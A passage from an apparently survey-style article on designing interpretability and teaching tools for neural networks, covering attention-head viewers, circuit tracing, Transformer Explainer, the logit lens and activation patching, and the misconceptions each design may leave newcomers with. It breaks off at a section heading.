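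Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. "Rarely" is a strong word for evidence drawn from earlier studies and a few worked examples, and they chose the line-width head partly because its behaviours separated cleanly. A random sample of heads would better show how often the two differ. The finding still matters for design, because an expert who sees a head's behaviour on only one kind of text can't tell whether it has other functions.

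An engineer who disabled the line-width head after looking only at passages with line breaks could also damage the model's handling of years and long words. To discover this beforehand, she needs passages from across the dataset, several metrics, and a way to try her own inputs. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues found using one type of sentence need the same checks, since some may have other functions in ordinary text.

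A newcomer doesn't run this risk. A student who watches one head link two words in one sentence correctly learns that heads move information between tokens, even if that head also does other things. Adding thousands of passages and a menu of metrics would only make this harder to see.

### Dividing the work between code and a graphical interface

Experts can program, so a designer doesn't have to put everything on the screen. Two widely available research tools, circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia, show what designers now put on the screen and what they leave to code.

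*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is software that traces how a model arrives at its next token. It requires transcoders, additional networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. The user writes a few lines of code to load a model with its transcoders and supply a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The program then calculates how much each active feature and input token directly affects other features and the likely next tokens. It produces a graph that can contain up to 7,500 features by default, according to the documentation.

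Nobody can read a graph that size, so the code also prunes it. In one example, the user keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output. A browser window then shows the remaining graph, and clicking a feature brings up the texts that activate it most. The user labels the feature with what it seems to mean and groups it with similar ones. The web address stores these labels and groups, so the user can extract the labelled features and test them in code. Setting a feature to a new value and running the model again shows whether the output changes as expected.

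This split makes sense because reading texts and naming features takes a person's judgement and goes much faster with a mouse, while calculation and repeated tests belong in code. Typing 185 sentences about cities into a browser, for example, would be tedious.

These tools are also becoming easier to access. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a public website where people can use them with "no setup and no GPU", the type of chip that normally runs large models. Users can generate circuit-tracer's graphs there by typing a prompt. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that by August 2025 they could change features on the website too. All the website's functions are also available from code, so a researcher can try an idea by hand and then automate it.

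Neuronpedia added HeadVis in June 2026, with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. Users can search for the heads that score highest on a chosen metric, and each head has a web address they can share with colleagues. Lin and Chanin generated all these displays from one public text collection, so the range of data shown depends on the choice of that collection. An engineer whose model reads medical notes would need to run her own notes through the model to see what its heads do with them.

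### What these designs cost

Much of the cost falls on the user before anything appears on the screen.

| Tool | What the user or developer supplies | Models it fits |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow graph visualiser | Sensible names in the code | TensorFlow models |
| ActiVis | Three added function calls | Classification models on Facebook's platform |
| LSTMVis | A file of hidden states and a configuration file | Any model that produces a vector at each step of a sequence |
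| HeadVis, run privately | Code to extract attention from the model, and a trained feature dictionary for attributions | Transformers with attention heads |
| circuit-tracer, run privately | A GPU and trained transcoders | Supported transformers |

ActiVis needed so little because Facebook employees trained their models on a single platform, while HeadVis has to work with whatever setup the user has. Anthropic released the interface and detailed specifications for the rest, but users must write the code that runs the model and gathers the data, a job Anthropic suggests giving to Claude. The public version also lacks the function that helped explain "Ivory" by ranking every head according to its attention between two chosen tokens. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code, so teams that adopt it must fix any problems themselves.

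Writing this code also risks errors that are hard to notice, because HeadVis will display any file in the right format, even if its numbers are wrong. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes one such error. An update to Hugging Face's model library changed the form in which the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned their activations. Code that took the first item of the result had previously got the activations for every text in a batch, but after the update it got only those for the first text. Many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message. Dumas's software runs tests whenever it loads a model, checking for example that each token's attention scores add up to one. A designer of any expert tool could sensibly do the same and show the results on the screen.

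The screens are crowded. Circuit-tracer has four panels, and the investigation of the "Ivory" head used lists of top tokens, passages, typed sentences, attributions and a ranking of other heads. Strobelt and colleagues found LSTMVis hard to use as a whole above 500 hidden states, and their newspaper model had 650. They tried filtering the states automatically, but the results became harder to interpret once they lost their connection to the data. They let the user do the filtering instead, which makes sense for people who know what they are looking for.

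Expert tools also rely on the user to know what a display cannot prove. Luger and colleagues treat the PCA map as a source of hypotheses, because behaviours that look separate on it might make no difference to the attention scores. Attributions can be incomplete too. Those for the line-width head seemed to show a rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that had not been visible in any display.

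Circuit-tracer's graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they often miss features that determine where an attention head attends. They also contain "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and a graph dominated by these may leave out the mechanism that matters. Hanna and colleagues explain these limitations in their paper, but someone who opens a shared link may not have read it, so a short warning next to the graph would be useful even for experts.

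Most of these tools work on only one kind of model, so people cannot use them after switching to another. LSTMVis is unusually flexible, and a biologist used it on a network that processes DNA sequences. But HeadVis calculates its metrics from a grid of attention scores, which most of Kimi K3's layers do not have, so a HeadVis user could not examine those layers.

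## Designing for newcomers

People who open a teaching tool usually aren't trying to fix a faulty model, so the designer can choose a model, a dataset and an example simply because they are easy to understand. But newcomers have nothing to compare the simplified version with. An expert who sees a network of six neurons knows roughly how it differs from ChatGPT, while a newcomer may think ChatGPT is the same thing with more neurons. For each thing a designer leaves out, it's therefore worth working out what a newcomer could wrongly conclude and how to check whether they have.

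### Three early tools

#### TensorFlow Playground

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a web page where people build and train a tiny network without writing code. It added direct manipulation, which means acting on the displayed object itself. The user clicks to add a layer or a neuron, presses play and watches the network learn. Every change is quick and easy to undo, and the tool's tagline is "You can't break it. We promise."

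The data are dots on a square, and the network usually has to separate two groups of them. Each dot is only two numbers, its horizontal position $x_1$ and vertical position $x_2$, so the tool can draw each neuron's response to every possible input as a small heatmap inside the neuron's box. Neurons in the first layer typically split the square along a straight line, and later neurons combine these splits into curved regions.

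Suppose one group of dots forms a ring around the other. A single neuron that receives only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't separate the groups, because its boundary is a straight line. The user can switch on $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ as extra inputs. Their sum is the squared distance from the centre, which is 0.25 for a dot at (0.3, 0.4) and 1 for a dot at (0.6, 0.8). Any threshold between those values separates the two dots, so one neuron can now separate the groups.

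The tool also lets users see when training fails. Setting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) to its maximum can leave the network with thick lines, harsh colours and no solution. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network failed to separate two interleaved spirals. Teachers can hide controls they don't need and share any set-up as a link, because the web address records the settings.

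The heatmaps could leave newcomers believing that engineers can see what any neuron does. With ten sample values per input, two inputs give 100 combinations to draw, but the 768 numbers that GPT-2 small holds for each token would give $10^{768}$. A teacher could check whether learners understand this limitation by asking how they would draw the same heatmap for a network that reads photographs. Learners who start describing one have not understood that there would be too many combinations to draw.

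#### GAN Lab

*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) also uses data points made of two numbers, but with a more complicated model, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces fake data, and the discriminator guesses whether each example is real or fake.

GAN Lab's main addition was letting learners run training in steps of different sizes. One button trains both networks once, and two others train only the generator or only the discriminator. A slow-motion mode breaks each network's turn into five steps: running the generator, running the discriminator, computing the loss, computing the gradients and updating the weights.

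If the learner trains only the generator, the fake dots move towards regions the discriminator currently classifies as real, and with more clicks they overshoot. If the learner trains only the discriminator, the dots stay still and the coloured background changes. Alternating between the two shows why each network needs the other, which is hard to see in a continuous run of thousands of steps. Kahng and colleagues also added an overview diagram after pilot users, some of them machine-learning experts, struggled with a version that had only a long list of settings.

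GANs often produce images, which contain thousands of numbers. Kahng and colleagues warn that some behaviour seen in a GAN that produces only two numbers may not carry over easily. Their example is mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same output every time, so all the fake dots land on one point. A learner who fixes this by removing a layer may believe that the same fix works for images. The right answer is uncertain, so asking learners won't show whether it does. The designer would have to repeat the experiment with an image model before teaching the fix as a rule.

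#### CNN Explainer

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) uses photographs to explain convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Its example is a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories, including pizzas, koalas and school buses, and classifies 70.8% of its validation images correctly.

Four instructors and 19 former students helped the CNN Explainer team identify what beginners find difficult. One of the main obstacles was connecting the arithmetic in a layer to the structure of the whole network, so the team added smooth transitions between the two. The learner starts with an overview of every layer. Clicking a neuron fades the distant layers and shows a kernel sliding over the neuron's inputs. Once the learner has seen where the calculation fits in the network, another click opens the formula, filled in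 with the real pixel values and weights.

Wang and colleagues left training out of their tool. Including it would have required large downloads and slow computation in the browser, and they thought explaining it would need a display that didn't fit with the rest. The learner sees only finished kernels and could suppose that an engineer wrote them by hand. Asking the learner where a kernel's nine numbers came from would reveal this misunderstanding immediately. The tool is also better at explaining how each operation works than why the network needs it. One student who tried it could do the arithmetic but said, "I don't know why we compute them."

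The team also included the flatten layer, which most tutorials skip, as Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) point out in *CNN 101*, a paper about the prototype. Just before the output, the network holds ten grids of 13 × 13 numbers. The flatten layer puts all 1,690 numbers in a row, and each of the ten categories has a weight for every number. If a diagram connects the ten grids directly to the ten categories, a learner could easily assume that each grid belongs to one category, and therefore that "pizza" depends on 169 numbers instead of 1,690.

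### Transformer Explainer

A convolutional network that processes photographs is fairly easy to draw because each layer's output still looks something like a picture. A transformer's layers, however, hold long vectors that people can't interpret by looking at them. Cho and colleagues designed Transformer Explainer to show where these vectors go and how their size changes, while hiding most of the individual numbers.

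#### A diagram that follows the tokens

Transformer Explainer borrows from the Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows how much of something, such as energy, flows from one place to another. Each token has its own band, whose width shows how many numbers are in the token's vector. The bands run from left to right through the model. They split into queries, keys and values for attention, rejoin, and widen in the MLP, where each vector temporarily grows from 768 numbers to 3,072.

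Colour also shows how the parts are related. Queries are blue and keys are red, so the attention scores computed from them are purple. Hovering over a vector reveals a strip of coloured cells, but Cho and colleagues intend these mostly as symbols and don't expect users to read them.

The learner can type any text and click Generate. The diagram updates with the new tokens, an animation shows them moving through the model, and the predicted token appears at the end of the text. Clicking again repeats the process with the longer text. After a few clicks, the learner can see that the model writes one token at a time and uses its own output as input.

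#### Detail on demand

The opening screen contains almost no mathematics. Learners can expand any part marked with a magnifying-glass icon, an approach known as progressive disclosure. When one part opens, the rest fades but stays in place.

When the learner expands attention, an animation plays in three stages. First, the queries and keys combine into a grid of scores. Then a second grid appears beside it, with the scores scaled and the later tokens masked. Finally, a third grid shows the scores as shares. The earlier grids stay on the screen, so the learner can compare them without having to remember them. Hovering over any cell shows its exact value.

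Cho and colleagues also added a 20-page guide after a usability test. It follows the data through the model, highlights the relevant part of the diagram in yellow and suggests things to click. Clicking a part of the diagram can open the matching page of the guide, so the learner doesn't have to search through an article.

#### One head at a time

Transformer Explainer shows one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at a time. The other heads in the block appear as a stack of cards behind it, and the remaining blocks appear as bands that fade into the distance. Users switch between heads and blocks with buttons.

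The original version went further and drew only the first head of the first block, with a visual hint that there were more. Three instructors, two of whom were co-authors, said this left the idea of multiple heads too abstract because learners couldn't compare them. It seems that learners needed to be able to view at least a few of the other heads.

HeadVis instead plots every head as a dot on one chart. Lin and Chanin give the example of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small recent model with 192 heads. An expert can spot an unusual head on the chart in seconds, whereas paging through all 192 would be tedious. But a newcomer couldn't interpret the chart without knowing what a head is and why anyone would sort heads by their induction score.

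Newcomers who see one attention head applied to one sentence may conclude that each head has a single, easily read function. Luger and colleagues found heads with several functions, and attention patterns that were typically harder to read in the middle layers than in the early ones. A tool that opens on an early layer therefore makes the model look easier to read than it is. Transformer Explainer lets people enter their own text, so a teacher can ask them to predict what the same head will do with a different sentence. Learners who are confident but wrong have probably generalised from the first sentence.

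#### Minor components as dots and lines

Cho and colleagues reduced four components to small marks after instructors warned that the extra mathematics could overwhelm beginners. Dots represent layer normalisation (which rescales a vector's numbers), activation functions and dropout, and lines represent residual connections. Hovering over a dot shows a short explanation.

A dot is enough to represent layer normalisation, which a beginner can safely ignore. Residual connections are harder to simplify because they form the residual stream, to which the attention heads and the MLP only add. Transformer Explainer draws wide coloured bands through attention and the MLP but shows the residual connection as a thin line, so a newcomer could easily conclude that every block produces a new vector from scratch. If one number in the vector is 0.8 and the attention heads contribute −0.1, the result is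 0.7, but this newcomer would expect −0.1. A good test of understanding is to ask what would happen to a token if the heads and the MLP in one block output only zeros. The token's vector would pass through that block unchanged.

Showing an activation function as a dot also understates what it does. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, so two layers of weights with nothing in between can do no more than one. A function that turns negative numbers into zero changes this. Starting from −1, multiplying by 2 gives −2, the function turns that into 0, and multiplying by 3 gives 0 instead of −6. Wang and colleagues, whose students asked why such functions were necessary, suggest letting users swap the function for a linear one and see how the predictions change. That would work well in Transformer Explainer too, although GPT-2 uses a smoother function.

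Some smaller choices in Transformer Explainer could also mislead people:

| What the learner sees | Possible false belief | A question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons that page through heads as well as blocks | Heads run one after another | Does the second head in a block use the first head's result? (No, they work in parallel.) |
| Detailed steps for attention and much less for the MLP | Attention does nearly all the work | Which has more weights in each block? (The MLP has about twice as many.) |
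| Dropout as part of the attention calculation | The model ignores some scores at random when it writes | Would the same text produce the same attention scores again? (Yes, dropout normally operates only during training.) |
| Small heatmaps standing in for large matrices | The matrices are as small as they look | How many numbers represent one token? (768.) |

The missing detail on the MLP is the most important of these gaps. Cho and colleagues say the MLP is the only one of their learning objectives without dedicated interactive elements, and they list it as future work.

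### What the temperature slider teaches

The last step is the one that learners can control most directly. Before the program turns GPT-2's scores for the next token into probabilities, it divides them by a number called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*. Suppose there are three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5, the division doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them.

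| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature makes the top candidate more likely, and a high one shifts probability to the others. The ranking is the same in all three rows, two of which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. In an example from Cho and colleagues, "visualize" falls from 73% to 22% when the temperature goes up, but it remains the most likely of the five candidates.

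The temperature slider is meant to correct the idea that temperature controls the model's creativity. Temperature only changes the odds in the random draw of the next token. The program applies it after the attention heads and MLPs have finished processing the current token, so it does not affect that processing.

#### Temperature and creativity

The creativity label for temperature has some basis, but users who raise the temperature hoping for better ideas will mostly get less predictable text. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, generated stories at different temperatures and found that temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible link between temperature and convergent creativity,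 which is broadly the kind needed to solve a set problem.

Moving the slider doesn't necessarily correct the misconception that it controls the model's creativity. One participant in the main study of Transformer Explainer praised the controls for showing "how much creativity I want it to have". Cho and colleagues quote the comment as evidence that interaction helped. It may have, but the participant clearly still held the misconception. Designers should therefore read users' written comments as well as their ratings of a feature.

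Lowering the temperature favours the highest-scoring token even if it is wrong, so students are also mistaken if they think it makes the model more accurate. If the token with a score of 2 is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its probability from 67% to 87%. A teacher can test for both misconceptions by asking which numbers stay the same when the slider moves. The expanded view helps because it shows the original scores next to the adjusted ones.

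#### Temperature combined with other settings

Transformer Explainer also has controls for top-k and top-p sampling, which draw only from the most likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of them. With *k* = 2 at temperature 1, it keeps the first two tokens in the three-token example and rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*.

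These settings interact with the temperature. With *p* = 0.8 at temperature 1, the first token's probability of 0.67 is below the threshold, so the program keeps two tokens. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.87, so the program discards the other two and the output is no longer random. Someone who tried only the temperature slider might think that 0.5 always leaves some variety. Transformer Explainer shows the calculation in order, from temperature to filter to final probabilities, which makes the interaction easier to follow than two separate sliders would.

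### Model size and learner control

At four bytes each, GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters take up roughly half a gigabyte, which a browser can download and run. Cho and colleagues split the model into pieces that download in parallel, and the browser keeps them for the next visit. They also supply five example prompts with stored results for people with slow connections. A model with 8 billion parameters would be a 16-gigabyte download even at two bytes each, far too much for a casual visitor.

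Tools that run entirely in the browser have dealt with this limit in different ways.

| Tool | Model | What the learner controls | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2 small, running live | The text, temperature and sampling method | The main steps, with more detail on request |
| LLM Visualization | A model with about 85,000 parameters, on a fixed example | The viewpoint and the pace | Every step of the arithmetic |
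| AnimatedLLM | Stored results from several larger models | Which prepared example to play, and the pace | Tokens, likely next tokens and an animated outline of the model |

A remote server can run a larger model on the learner's own text, but somebody then has to operate and pay for it.

#### Every number in a tiny model

Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes LLM Visualization, a three-dimensional walkthrough by Brendan Bycroft. The model it shows is about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-2 small and only sorts six letters into alphabetical order. Each number in the model appears as a cell that the user can inspect.

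This is the best of the three for a programmer who wants to understand every multiplication, because it shows each one instead of a summary. Cho and colleagues object that it has no levels of abstraction and may overwhelm beginners, which seems right for most of the people they had in mind. They also object that users can't enter their own text. A browser could easily run a model this small on other letters, so the fixed example looks like a deliberate choice. It lets the written explanation refer to the exact numbers on the screen.

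Sorting letters has one correct answer, but most sentences can continue in many ways. A learner could therefore come away thinking that a language model looks up the correct next word, or that someone programmed it with rules for sorting. Asking learners for the correct word after "My favourite food is" should reveal the first misconception, and asking them who wrote the sorting rules should reveal the second. Hackaday also says that larger models work on the same principles. This is true of GPT-2, but much less true of a model like Kimi K3, in which most layers have no attention grid.

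#### Stored results from larger models

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) plays back saved results instead of running a model live. Kasner and Dušek ran several models, including Olmo 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, on hand-picked prompts, and the website shows the results as animations that the user can pause or step through. The animations cover both text generation and training, each in a simple and a detailed version. The website works on a phone and includes prompts in English, Czech, French, Ukrainian and Chinese, so a class can compare how a model splits up text in different languages.

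Kasner and Dušek made the tool partly because they considered Transformer Explainer too technical for lay users, even though Cho and colleagues had designed it for non-experts. Both teams could be right, since non-experts differ in how much technical detail suits them. A curious accountant may be happy with matrices that appear on request, while a class of fifteen-year-olds may need a lesson with no matrices at all.

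Learners can't use a recording to test their own ideas, such as whether a different name would change the prediction. They may also think that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that its answers are always as interesting as the hand-picked ones. A teacher can ask what would happen if someone ran the prompt again. The designer could prevent much of these misunderstandings by storing several different continuations of one prompt, including a bad one.

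#### A live model that is out of date

Transformer Explainer avoids these problems, but only by using GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions and may respond to a question with more questions. A newcomer could conclude that chatbots are much less capable than people say.

Learners could also conclude that predicting the next token is all there is to know about a modern AI system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) presents that description as accurate at the level of mechanism but misleading as a complete account. A model connected to tools can use its predictions to choose actions, receive the results as new text and continue from there. Transformer Explainer has no such loop. Asking learners which abilities a current chatbot has that the model on the screen lacks should show whether they have noticed the difference.

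A designer could combine two of these approaches by running GPT-2 live and, for a few of the example prompts, showing a stored response from a much larger model beside GPT-2's. Learners could experiment with the small model and still see how much it differs from current models.

### Finding false beliefs that nobody predicted

Asking people to explain something in their own words can reveal mistakes that the designer did not think to ask about. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students explained in writing, before and after training small language models, why such models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The researchers sorted 162 pairs of answers into eight categories. Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10.

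One explanation was that the model "searches the web", which most designers would probably have predicted. Another was that it "mistranslates from English to Finnish". Few people would think to put that in a multiple-choice quiz, but it is a reasonable guess for a student who writes to a chatbot in Finnish and sometimes gets odd sentences back. A designer who collected a dozen such explanations from early users would know which simplifications needed a note on the screen.

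## Adapting a research technique for non-experts

Transformer Explainer and similar tools teach people what a transformer consists of. Finding out how a model arrived at a particular answer requires a different kind of tool. Researchers already have several, and two projects from 2026 tried to make such tools usable by non-experts. PatchLens replaces the researchers' code with a grid of words that people can click and drag. ELIA keeps the researchers' charts and adds written explanations from a second model.

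### The logit lens

A language model normally converts a token's vector into scores for the vocabulary only after the last layer. The logit lens runs the same conversion early, on the vector that the residual stream holds after any layer:

$$s_{\ell,i} = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,i})$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector of token *i* after layer $\ell$, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores, which researchers call logits. Sorting the scores lets a person read the vector as a ranked list of words.

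Suppose a vector has only two numbers and is not rescaled. In the matrix, "Paris" has the weights (2, −1) and "Rome" has (0, 1). After layer 10 the vector is (1, 3), so "Paris" scores 2 − 3 = −1 and "Rome" scores 3. Layer 11 then adds (3, −2), which makes the vector (4, 1), so "Paris" scores 7 and "Rome" scores 1. A user who looked only at layer 10 would see "Rome" ranked first, even though the model goes on to answer "Paris".

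Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate the technique on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model, using the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At the token "Tower", the layer-20 vector ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word after "The Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the vector holds information about the landmark's location rather than an early guess at the next token.

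The lens can also miss information that later layers use but that never appears among the top words, and on some models it hardly works. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two older open models. One difficulty is that layers may represent the same feature differently, while the conversion step suits only the last layer. A cell full of nonsense is therefore poor evidence that the layer contains nothing useful.

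### Activation patching

A readable word in the middle of the model may play no part in the answer. Activation patching tests this by changing the vector and watching what happens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Choose two similar prompts, a source and a target, that lead to different answers.
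2. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the target prompt and note its answer.
4. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the source.
5. Compare the two answers to the target prompt.

In the PatchLens example, the source is the Eiffel Tower prompt and the target is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". The user copies the layer-20 vector from "Tower" onto "um". The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model answers "Paris".

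#### What one patch proves

This patch shows that, for these two prompts, the vector at that one place carried enough information to change the answer from Rome to Paris. It doesn't show that the information is stored only there, or that the same place matters for other landmarks. It also doesn't identify the component that supplied the information, because a vector at layer 20 already includes the contributions of every earlier layer.

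Researchers therefore repeat the experiment at many layers and tokens and with many pairs of prompts. The largest model in PatchLens has 126 layers, so testing each token of a ten-token prompt at every layer would take 1,260 patches for one pair of prompts.

Lincroft and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the learner establishes that the answer depended on the words visible in the cell. The patch copies the whole vector, which the ranked words only partly describe, so something else in the vector could have changed the answer.

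A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If a researcher runs the model on two random words and restores only the head's output from the "Nobel Peace" run, the model doesn't predict "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. But the reverse experiment shows that the head is essential, since putting its output from the random words into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the answer.

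Restoring an answer tests whether an activation is sufficient, and breaking one tests whether it is necessary. The second test can also mislead if the model has backup components, like the spare name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution.

The choice of prompts also determines what a patch can find. Their examples show how one sentence can serve three different experiments:

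| Source prompt | Target prompt | What the patch helps to locate |
|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | "The Colosseum is in" | Information about the landmark |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | "The Colosseum is in" | The language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" | "The Colosseum is in the city of" | Which fact the prompt asks for |

None of these patches would reveal a component that does the same job in both prompts. An expert remembers such limits almost automatically, but a newcomer sees only that "Rome" changed to "Paris".

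### What happened when philosophy students tried the logit lens

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave the 13 philosophy graduate students the logit lens in close to its usual research form. The students worked in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results appeared as heatmaps with layers along one axis and tokens along the other. Ten of the 13 said they were "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and participants had trouble connecting the heatmaps to the residual stream.

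Even so, nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. The student looking for gender stereotypes wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last one produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

The prompt asks for a female counterpart, and "steward" may simply be the first part of "stewardess", so we can't conclude that the model had a stereotype and then suppressed it. To learn more, the student would have to try many occupations and compare them with prompts that don't mention gender. The student recognised the problem, and was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another student generated many variants, but then had more graphs than they could look at.

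The workshop is good evidence that people without a machine-learning background can engage with the technique, but weak evidence that they can discover anything with it. The participants lacked experience in designing experiments, and improving the chart would not fix that.

The model caused some of the difficulty. The students didn't expect it to predict a next token at every position in the prompt, and an unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session. Several doubted that the technique applied to their questions, because the workshop used a base model, which continues text and isn't trained to act as an assistant.

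Some students, including the one with a computer science background, were less confident afterwards that they understood language models. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. They may be right, but the surveys and field notes can't rule out ordinary confusion.

### How PatchLens deals with five difficulties

Lincroft and colleagues drew five design challenges from the workshop and earlier research:

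1. A model's internal state has no form that people can read.
2. A single patch or reading is only part of an experiment.
3. A result that would inform a researcher can look like a malfunction to a newcomer.
4. The result doesn't show how much it proves.
5. The model under study behaves differently from a familiar chatbot.

#### Reading and patching in one grid

PatchLens makes the internal state readable by showing it as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word that the logit lens ranks first, and darker shading means a higher probability. The researchers' heatmap is similar and also often prints a word in each cell. The main additions in PatchLens are arrows that follow the residual stream from layer to layer and cells that users can click. Clicking a cell lists its top ten words and highlights the cells that could have influenced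 it, which are always in earlier layers and never in the rows of later tokens.

The user also patches with this grid, by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto the other's at the same layer. A third grid then shows the result, with different colours for the inserted cell, the cells that changed because of it and the cells the patch couldn't reach. In the notebook, even a simple question had required several Python calls.

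Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, so users of larger models have to collapse some layers or show, for example, every second one. PatchLens also uses the plain logit lens, although more accurate versions exist. Those have to be fitted to each model separately, and users would need an explanation of a step that the model itself doesn't perform. This seems a sensible compromise for newcomers, provided they know that the words shown are approximate.

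#### Supplying the question and checking the prompts

Dragging removes the need to program but doesn't help users choose a good prompt. A prompt that ends with a complete sentence may produce only a full stop. If the answer consists of several tokens, the grid shows only a fragment of it. A patching experiment also needs two prompts that differ in just one respect.

PatchLens therefore starts with guided activities that provide the question, the prompts and an explanation of the result. In one unit, the prompt mentions a favourite colour that the user supposedly named earlier, and the model has to fill it in. The model can only guess, because it has access only to the prompt. Hints appear only on request. The first is about what to look at, later ones suggest particular rows or prompts, and the last loads a working experiment. Learners can switch to their own prompts at any time.

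The third difficulty is that someone whose first patch does nothing can't know whether they have learned something, chosen a bad prompt or found a bug. Activity designers address this by checking every supplied prompt in advance, but learners who see only successful patches may expect most patches to succeed.

A designer could include one example that is meant to have no effect. Both example prompts begin with "The", and a token can't draw on later ones, so the vector for that word is the same in both runs. If a learner drags it from one run to the other, the answer will stay "Rome". A learner who can explain why has understood something about the model, and will be less likely to blame the tool the next time dragging a vector changes nothing.

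#### Putting the caveats beside the results

Newcomers may forget a warning on the first screen by the time they reach a striking result ten minutes later. Lincroft and colleagues therefore pair each view with a plain explanation of what the technique does and doesn't show. They also provide a glossary, a guide to the grid and a list of common questions for each unit.

They concede that this version only partly meets its own standard. The third grid shows "Paris" in place of "Rome" without making the limits of a single patch obvious. A line beneath it could state the limit and give the learner a next step: "This worked for one pair of prompts, at one layer and one token. Try another landmark."

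#### Running large models remotely

The models run on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, so a browser can display results from models too large for it to download. Users can choose models ranging from GPT-2 to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. However, this makes the interface dependent on servers run by others.

A larger model still lacks a chatbot's memory and web search. Three opening slides warn users about this difference, and the activity used in the later trial explains that the model predicts at every position, must be run again for each new token and draws only on its weights and the prompt. The Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, are closer to current systems than GPT-2 is, but still not very close.

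### ELIA's written explanations

PatchLens users have to learn to read a new display. Eidt and Feldhus tried to reduce this work with ELIA, which adds written explanations to its charts. The model under study is OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model that accepts both images and text, writes the explanations. It receives a picture of each chart and a summary of the important numbers, and produces a few paragraphs in English or German.

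ELIA has three pages. The first shows an attribution heatmap, and the second compares the user's prompt with 120 kinds of task, such as translation or naming capitals. For each kind *c*, the program takes a set $P_c$ of five example prompts and averages their last-layer activations at the final token:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{p \in P_c} h(p)$$

Eidt and Feldhus call this average a function vector. The program measures how closely the activation for the user's prompt matches the direction of each function vector. It also shows the prompt among the groups on a three-dimensional map.

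The worked example is "The capital of France is", which scores highly for "Country Capitals". The high score is less impressive because the same sentence is among the examples listed for that category. A prompt about a capital that isn't in the examples would be a better demonstration.

The third page shows a circuit graph, similar to those from circuit-tracer, that links features in successive layers to the answer. Here the vision-language model also uses the tokens that activate each feature most to label it, for example as "identifying country capitals", before explaining the whole graph.

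#### Checking the text claim by claim

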